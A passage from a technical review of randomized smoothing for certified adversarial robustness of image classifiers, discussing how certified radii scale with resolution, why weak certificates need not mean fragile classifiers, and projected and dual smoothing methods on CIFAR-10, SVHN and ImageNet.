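so the base classifier sees the same distribution of noisy images as before and casts the same votes. The certified ℓ2 radius is proportional to the noise added to the large image, so it grows b-fold. Since √d also grows b-fold, the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same:

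bR / (b√d) = R / √d

The stronger noise thus offsets the whole √d loss. When images grow from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, for example, σ can rise from 0.5 to 2.0. For a class with 90% of the votes, the ℓ2 radius then rises from 0.64 to 2.56, and the guaranteed change per value stays at 1.7 brightness levels.

Cohen and colleagues proved the result for images whose width is doubled. It also applies to detailed photographs if each pixel of the small image is the average of a block of pixels in the large one. The best attainable certificate per pixel therefore need not get worse as resolution rises. The noise level of 4.7 also seems less damaging, because averaging 7 × 7 blocks of a 224 × 224 image reduces it to 0.68 on a 32 × 32 image. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifiers were still right 66% of the time at a noise level of 0.5 and 47% at 1.0.

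An experiment by Blum and colleagues supports this reading. They resized CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, in proportion to √d. They also scaled up the attacks used in training. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar at all three sizes. They present this as confirmation that the certified radius is proportional to σ/√d. But the similar curves also mean that the classifiers tolerated the stronger noise on larger images, so the guarantee per pixel did not shrink.

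With real photographs, the offset depends on whether the class information is in coarse or fine detail. Averaging erases detail finer than a block, which probably matters little for recognising a dish of food. But it could make a classifier fail if it has to identify an image generator from faint traces, as in the experiment with photographs at four resolutions. In that case, σ could not grow in proportion to √d without reducing accuracy.

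The results for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 suggest that the offset is only partial in practice. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and one of 3.0 on ImageNet both correspond to about two brightness levels per input value. Certified accuracy was 43% at the CIFAR-10 radius and 12% at the ImageNet radius. The comparison is rough because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

### A weak guarantee does not mean a fragile classifier

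The limits above concern what someone can prove from the votes alone. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the certificate depends only on the class probability, so smoothing works with any classifier without modification. But the certificate must then also hold for the worst classifier that could have produced those votes. In Kumar and colleagues' proof, that classifier adds up all the pixel values, and a network for photographs need not behave that way.

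The certified radius can be far smaller than the true distance to an error. Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional base classifier that gives one label in an interval around zero and another label everywhere else. If noise centred on zero falls inside the interval 46% of the time, the base classifier returns the outer label 54% of the time, so the smoothed classifier returns it too. Moving the input in either direction makes the outer label more frequent, so no perturbation of any size changes the smoothed label. Yet with σ = 1 the certified radius at zero is only 0.1. For a linear classifier with two classes, however, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

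A certificate that stops at R therefore doesn't show whether an error exists just beyond R. A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and the gap between these can be wide. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which allows a change of a third of a brightness level at every value. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained transformer kept 71% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to four levels per value, but without a proof. So a certified ℓ∞ radius that shrinks as 1/√d is not evidence that errors move closer to the image as d grows.

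### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Blum and colleagues suggested getting around their limit by first reducing the dimension of the images. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) proposes adding noise only within a subspace that nearly contains the image. This reduces the total noise at a given σ, so the classifier may tolerate a larger σ.

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) project the image onto its first k principal components, add noise to the k resulting coefficients, reconstruct the image and classify it. If smoothing certifies a radius R in the reduced space, the label stays the same under every perturbation whose projection is no longer than R. The certified region is a cylinder, because changes in the d − k discarded directions have no effect, however large.

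As with any projection, the retained directions stay open to attack, so the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is only R. In the experiments, R was similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing. One possible reason is that a network trained on noisy images already learns to ignore noise in directions where the images hardly vary. The gain appears only in the volume of the certified region, measured against a volume of 1 for the cube of all possible images:

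| Dataset and method | Accuracy without attack | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10^(−4377) |
| CIFAR-10, 450 components | 85.8% | 10^(−3175) |
| SVHN, ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10^(−4280) |
| SVHN, 150 components | 91.4% | 10^(−1578) |

Because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, increasing the region's volume by 1,202 orders of magnitude is equivalent to making the region about 2.5 times as wide in each direction.

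To test whether the added volume protects against real attacks, Pfrommer and colleagues also attacked an unprotected network using only low-variance components. These attacks were much more successful than random noise, so errors exist in those directions. But the attacks needed roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget of unrestricted PGD for a comparable success rate. The cylinder therefore removes a real weakness, but one that takes a larger perturbation to exploit than others do. For ImageNet, the researchers expected a larger gain in volume but lacked the memory to compute it.

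*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits the image into two smaller ones and smooths each separately. It builds on a result by Wu and colleagues (2021), which limits the certified ℓ2 radius for input dimension d to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a share of the noise roughly equal to the leading label's vote share. The paper takes this to mean that the certified radius shrinks as d grows, but that follows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ for any large d.

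A simple calculation shows what splitting can achieve. Suppose that there are two classes, the system averages the vote shares from the two halves, and each half gives the correct label a share s. The attacker does best by dividing the perturbation equally between them, and the certified radius becomes

√2 · σ · Φ⁻¹(s)

which is 41% larger than for the whole image if σ and s are unchanged. However, each half has only half as many pixels to average. For an image made of copied pixels, the noise in each half must be weaker by a factor of √2 to leave s unchanged, which cancels the gain. Splitting should help more when the network for the whole image makes poor use of its redundant pixels.

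*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) has a similar name but addresses a different problem, the need to choose one noise level σ for all images. It proves that σ can vary with the input as long as it is constant within each certified region, and reports strong performance at both small and large radii, which no fixed σ achieved.
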